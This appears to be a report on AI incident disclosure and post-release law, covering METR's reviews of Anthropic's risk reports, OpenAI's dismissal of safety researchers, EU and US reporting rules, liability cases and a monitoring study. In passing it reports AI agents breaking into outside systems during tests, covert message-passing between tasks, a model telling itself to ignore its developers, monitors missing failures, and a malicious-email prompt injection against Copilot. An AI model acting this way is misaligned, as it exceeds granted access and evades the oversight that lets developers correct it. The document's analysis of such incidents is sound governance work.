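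Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. This best guess rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable.

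The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But withholding them left the public with too favourable a picture of the monitoring. A company in this position could publish the number and general type of the failures and keep the details private.

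METR's access was limited too. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

The October verdict resembled one from May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because it came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it.

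Access had improved by November. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe any that mattered to the conclusions. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

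The public still has to trust somebody's judgement when outside review works this way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies, because they don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good benchmark scores may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra concludes that standards can't develop while the evidence stays hidden. METR's October review supports this argument, because the withheld examples changed the opinion of the experts who saw them.

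### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. By 2 October, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its disclosure process, the press had reported that the company fired three researchers for allegedly sharing sensitive information with an outside group (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

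OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote in a public letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting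 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still break a rule about which documents may leave the company. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in such rules, because leaked security details could lead to another break-in.

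The case's effect on other employees may matter more than its merits. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI's disclosure process starts with an employee flagging an incident, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably flag fewer incidents. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing the rules for talking to evaluators and letting evaluators request documents directly, so that individual researchers don't have to decide what to hand over.

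### Reasons to wait and reasons to tell

Companies give four main reasons for delaying disclosure, and each justifies a different kind of delay:

- **Investigation.** Early accounts are often wrong. But Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July after a quick search and added the fourth on 9 September. If it had waited for the full search, the public would have learned of the first three 41 days later. The correction did little harm.
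- **Security.** Publishing how a system failed can help attackers before anyone has repaired it. This is a strong reason to withhold technical details and to tell the affected organisation first. It is a weak reason to hide that something happened. OpenAI published a short account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and its full technical report 36 days later.
- **Privacy.** Transcripts may contain personal or confidential information. A company can still publish dates, counts and a general description.
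- **Legal exposure.** After the Hugging Face incident, 15 states demanded that evidence be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Lawyers will naturally advise caution, but this kind of delay mainly protects the company.

Users need to hear about failures in time to recheck their work or change an agent's permissions. Other developers need to hear about them too, because their models may soon fail in the same way. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A laboratory that hears in July about agents passing messages between supposedly separate tasks can check its own systems that week.

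A short early notice would meet these needs, and OpenAI's framework already permits one. Requiring one when a case involves other organisations would fix the weakest part of the process.

Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing problems it did not have to disclose, but its candour also led to headlines about missing bioweapon filters. A competitor with the same fault could avoid those headlines by saying nothing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune that existing American transparency laws would not cover the recent incidents, and he wants legislators to expand them.

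### What an incident report should contain

A report filed promptly can still mislead, as Cruise's did when it left out the worst part of a crash. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose what incident reports should contain so that investigators can find the cause. They distinguish three kinds of cause. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

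One incident can involve all three. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database while tidying up old files. The developer may have rewarded finished tasks too heavily in training, the customer may have given the agent more access than it needed, and the agent may have mistaken the live database for a copy. Each cause needs a different repair, often by a different company.

| Information | What goes in the report | What the company keeps for investigators |
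|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted record, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Full inputs, outputs and reasoning, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| The system | Exact model and system version, settings such as temperature, and a link to the system card | Training methods, test results, and a log of changes to the model and the software around it |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what access it needs | What the agent did with the tool, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

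Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe what happened but omit the information needed to explain why the assistant complied. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the fix removed the cause. The logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences would help. However, the reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and OpenAI's finding about Astra suggests that it may become less useful as evidence.

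No one can properly investigate a fault that a company notices late unless the company has kept its logs long enough. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it had kept those test transcripts for far longer than 30 days. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where an agent handles money or other high-risk tasks. That seems a reasonable compromise between investigation and privacy.

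Their list is designed for finding causes, so a report for the public should also give the dates when the incident began and when the company noticed and repaired it. It should state how many runs or conversations the company searched, because nine incidents in 43 runs and four in 481 million transcripts call for very different responses. It should also include instructions for the people affected.

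Somebody also has to receive the report and act on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who submits and receives reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous, how reporting is enforced, and what happens afterwards. OpenAI has decided who may flag an incident and when the public should hear about it, but nobody outside the company can penalise it for missing its own deadline.

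## What European and American law requires after release

European and American law now sets several deadlines for disclosing AI incidents, and a company that misses one risks a fine. Some of these deadlines don't apply yet, and most cover only very serious harm.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, and it sets separate ones for two groups of products. *High-risk systems* are those that companies sell for purposes the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as ranking job applicants, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. *General-purpose models*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, can do many tasks, and other companies often build products on them.

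### High-risk systems

Article 72 requires the developer of the recruitment product discussed earlier, which marks applicants down because of their names, to have a written monitoring plan and follow it for as long as the product is in use. *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (Springlex, 2024) requires the developer to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, from deployers or other sources, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The developer could compare how the product ranks people with similar qualifications but different names across all the employers that use it.

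If the comparison reveals discrimination, Article 20 requires the developer to correct the product immediately, or to disable, withdraw or recall it, and to tell the employers. Employers must also watch how the product performs, report problems to the developer, and stop using it if it appears dangerous.

Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination in hiring would usually belong in the last group. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the developer must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and in most cases no later than 15 days after learning of it. It may send an incomplete report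 first and the rest later.

Article 73's 15-day reporting deadline depends heavily on the monitoring that Article 72 requires. A developer that never compares the rankings will never learn of the discrimination, so the 15 days will never begin.

The developer must then investigate without delay, and it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It doesn't need their permission, so informing them should hardly delay a rollback. A careful developer would keep a copy of the faulty version anyway.

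### The postponed dates

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed most of them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 formally kept their original date but have little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply.

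Official guidance is late as well. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves developers of hiring tools three months to use it. Its guidance on Article 73 was due by August 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission had published only a draft by September 2025 and no final version by July 2026.

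Systems already on sale when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their developer significantly changes the design. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from recertifying products they designed under older rules. But it also leaves out the systems that most need monitoring, since a model that nobody has updated for years is the most likely to no longer suit its users. It may even discourage repairs, because a developer that replaces a poor model with a much better one takes on every duty in the Act, all of which it could have avoided by leaving the old model alone.

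Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for this purpose, and also general image tools if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards, including measures to correct misuse that people observe or report. A response as slow as X's to the complaints about Grok in January could now be a breach in itself. The same amendment gave the Commission's AI Office authority over AI systems built into very large platforms and over the companies that provide those systems. Ofcom, by contrast, could not include xAI in its British investigation.

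### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation up to date and give the companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. A developer that changes a model therefore has to revise its documents, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them.

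Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning their abilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries this risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these phrases into specific commitments:

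- **Monitoring.** The developer gathers evidence after release about whether the model's systemic risks are still acceptable, for example from users' reports. It also gives independent evaluators free access to its most capable models.
- **Updates.** The developer sends the AI Office a report on each model and revises it when something materially undermines the case that the model is safe. For its most capable models it does so at least every six months, with some exceptions.
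- **Incidents.** After the first report on an incident, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

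The Code's monitoring would probably have missed several of the faults in released models, because it concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A chatbot that flatters people about their business plans, or a coding tool that loses the reasoning behind an edit, doesn't clearly fall under any of them. That focus is defensible in a law about catastrophes, but it leaves ordinary faults to consumer law and the courts.

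### What developers must report, and how fast

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. Both cover developers of *frontier models*, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions and finds that New York has adopted California's term, "critical safety incident".

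| Rule | Incident | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, high-risk systems | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2 days |
| | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | Same | 15 days |
| EU Article 55, with the Code's deadlines | Disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | 2 days |
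| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | Same | 5 days |
| | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm | Same | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

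A critical safety incident can take four forms. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

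This definition would not cover most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The incident in which the unreleased Astra model generated instructions to itself to ignore its developers comes closer to the fourth form, but it would qualify only if OpenAI concluded that the behaviour materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project was therefore largely right that existing American transparency laws don't cover such cases.

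California's fourth category still improves on the European definition, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as based mainly on harm that has already happened. Both fall far short of a general duty to report near misses.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and it bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

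### The Commission's first cases

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. An implementing regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must give access for tests and how they can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines them.

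The Commission's first targets appear to be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

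On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore neither confirmed a formal investigation of either company nor made a formal finding against one.

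The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts some research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Some lawyers argue that the break-ins happened during testing and so fall outside the Act.

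The Commission has at least three possible answers:

- The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model goes on the market, so it doesn't cover tests of a model that customers can already use.
- The agents acted on real organisations' computers. The companies can reply that real-world testing means a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that they never meant their agents to leave the test environment.
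- The duty to assess systemic risk covers a model's whole life, which the Commission's guidelines date from the start of its main training run. On this view, the break-ins are evidence that the companies assessed the risks of their models badly, whether or not the tests themselves were exempt.

The third answer seems the strongest, because it doesn't require the Commission to regulate the tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory. But this theory works best for models that later went on sale. If a company abandons a dangerous model after a test, the Act may not apply, even if the test did the same damage to an outside organisation. The EU could close this gap without affecting ordinary research by requiring a report whenever a test affects people or systems outside the laboratory.

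The AI Office also has limited staff for such technical cases. Of its 140 staff members, 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*), and they have to supervise every major developer that sells in Europe. They can consult a panel of independent scientists, which the European Commission says held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October.

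### Who pays when a product causes harm

Fines go to governments, so an injured person usually has to sue for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

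The most important change concerns defects that arise after a product goes on sale. Suppose a company launches an app in January 2027 that calculates doses of children's medicine, and an update in 2028 makes it confuse two strengths of syrup. Under the old directive, from 1985, the company could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from an update within the company's control, or from the company's failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that hosts its own model nearly always controls its updates. A substantially modified product can also count as a new one, so an app first sold before the deadline may come under the new rules after a major update.

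Two other provisions strengthen the duties to monitor and keep records. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. The company can try to rebut either presumption, but it will need good logs.

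The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. The rejected job applicant would have to rely on equality law, and a software company that lost a week's work to a faulty coding tool would have to rely on its contract.

It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because information as such is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a woman who had followed a newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper defective. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is the same kind of error. The injured person has the better argument, because a chatbot's software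 produces the dose, while a newspaper only carries its author's words, and a fault in the software can give thousands of people the same wrong dose. Courts have yet to settle the question.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts apply state law, and many claims against chatbot companies allege a failure to warn. An influential summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), would require a seller to warn people after a sale if four conditions hold:

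1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify the people at risk, and they probably don't know of the danger.
3. It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the cost of the warning.

A maker of kitchen knives often doesn't meet the second and third conditions, because it doesn't know who bought its knives. A chatbot company can show a message to every user at almost no cost, so disputes over chatbots will mostly concern what the company knew and whether a warning would have helped.

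In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of an app that lets users talk to fictional characters after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the claims about failure to warn. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and at that stage she declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can get past an early motion to dismiss.

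In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes and the journalist had quickly established that the story was false. General warnings can therefore help protect a developer from liability, at least when the user has reason to check the answer. They will probably offer less protection when the user is a distressed teenager who trusts the chatbot. The ruling came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

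In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms by getting around its safeguards.

If the allegation is true, the flags help the family show what OpenAI knew, and some company lawyers may conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor conversations. In most states they would be mistaken, because a company can also be liable for what it should have known, and one with a billion users would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen conversations about suicide. Legislators still have good reason to specify what a company must do after a flag, so that companies that monitor carefully aren't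 worse off than those that don't.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

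The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). The inquiry has not established that either company broke the law.

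The FTC can act against a company that promises customers a safeguard and then leaves it switched off for months, because the agency can compare the promise with the facts. Acting against a company that promises nothing is much harder, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep system cards vague. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this general power, but it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

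### How much monitoring companies do

All these rules depend on companies looking for failures in their own products. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure whether companies do this, using 480 incidents since 2020 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They used software to search the reports for signs of monitoring, disclosure and other measures that European law or American guidance calls for.

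Companies' own monitoring found only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The researchers classed 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant because they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

That label is misleading because the figure measures what the press wrote about monitoring, not how many companies broke the law. A news story about a chatbot's mistake seldom describes the company's monitoring system, so the omission is little evidence of whether the company had one. Article 72 also had no practical effect during the period, many of the systems would not count as high-risk, and some were never on sale in Europe. The researchers did not check their automated coding against the judgement of legal experts.

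The researchers acknowledge a different weakness in the 5% figure. When a company quietly finds and fixes a fault, journalists have nothing to report. Suppose companies' systems have 1,000 faults. Staff find 900, of which five reach the news, and outsiders find the other 100, all of which reach the news. The database will then contain 105 incidents, and outsiders will have found 95% of them, although staff found 90% of all the faults.

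In the study, 21 of the 24 incidents that companies themselves found (87.5%) showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). The researchers recommend that companies adopt internal monitoring first, partly because of this gap.

But the researchers had used the method of detection as one sign of compliance, so an incident found by a company's monitoring counted, almost by definition, as evidence that the company had monitoring. They correctly report that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but a statistical test can't correct for a link that the coding rule created. A fairer test would leave the method of detection out of the score and measure whether companies that found a fault themselves repaired it sooner or warned more of the people affected.

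Their comparison using the American guidance is somewhat better because it also counts corrections, disclosures and withdrawals. On that measure, 95.8% of the internally found incidents scored well or moderately, compared with 58.1% of the other incidents. But the measure still includes evidence of monitoring, and careful companies may be better at both finding and fixing faults.

Records from inside companies would give a more reliable answer than news reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite one study of such records, from generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Monitors probably do worse with bad advice from a chatbot, which is harder for a program to recognise than a crashed server. A regulator could learn how often monitors succeed by asking every developer to state whether a person or a monitor first noticed each serious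 incident it reports.
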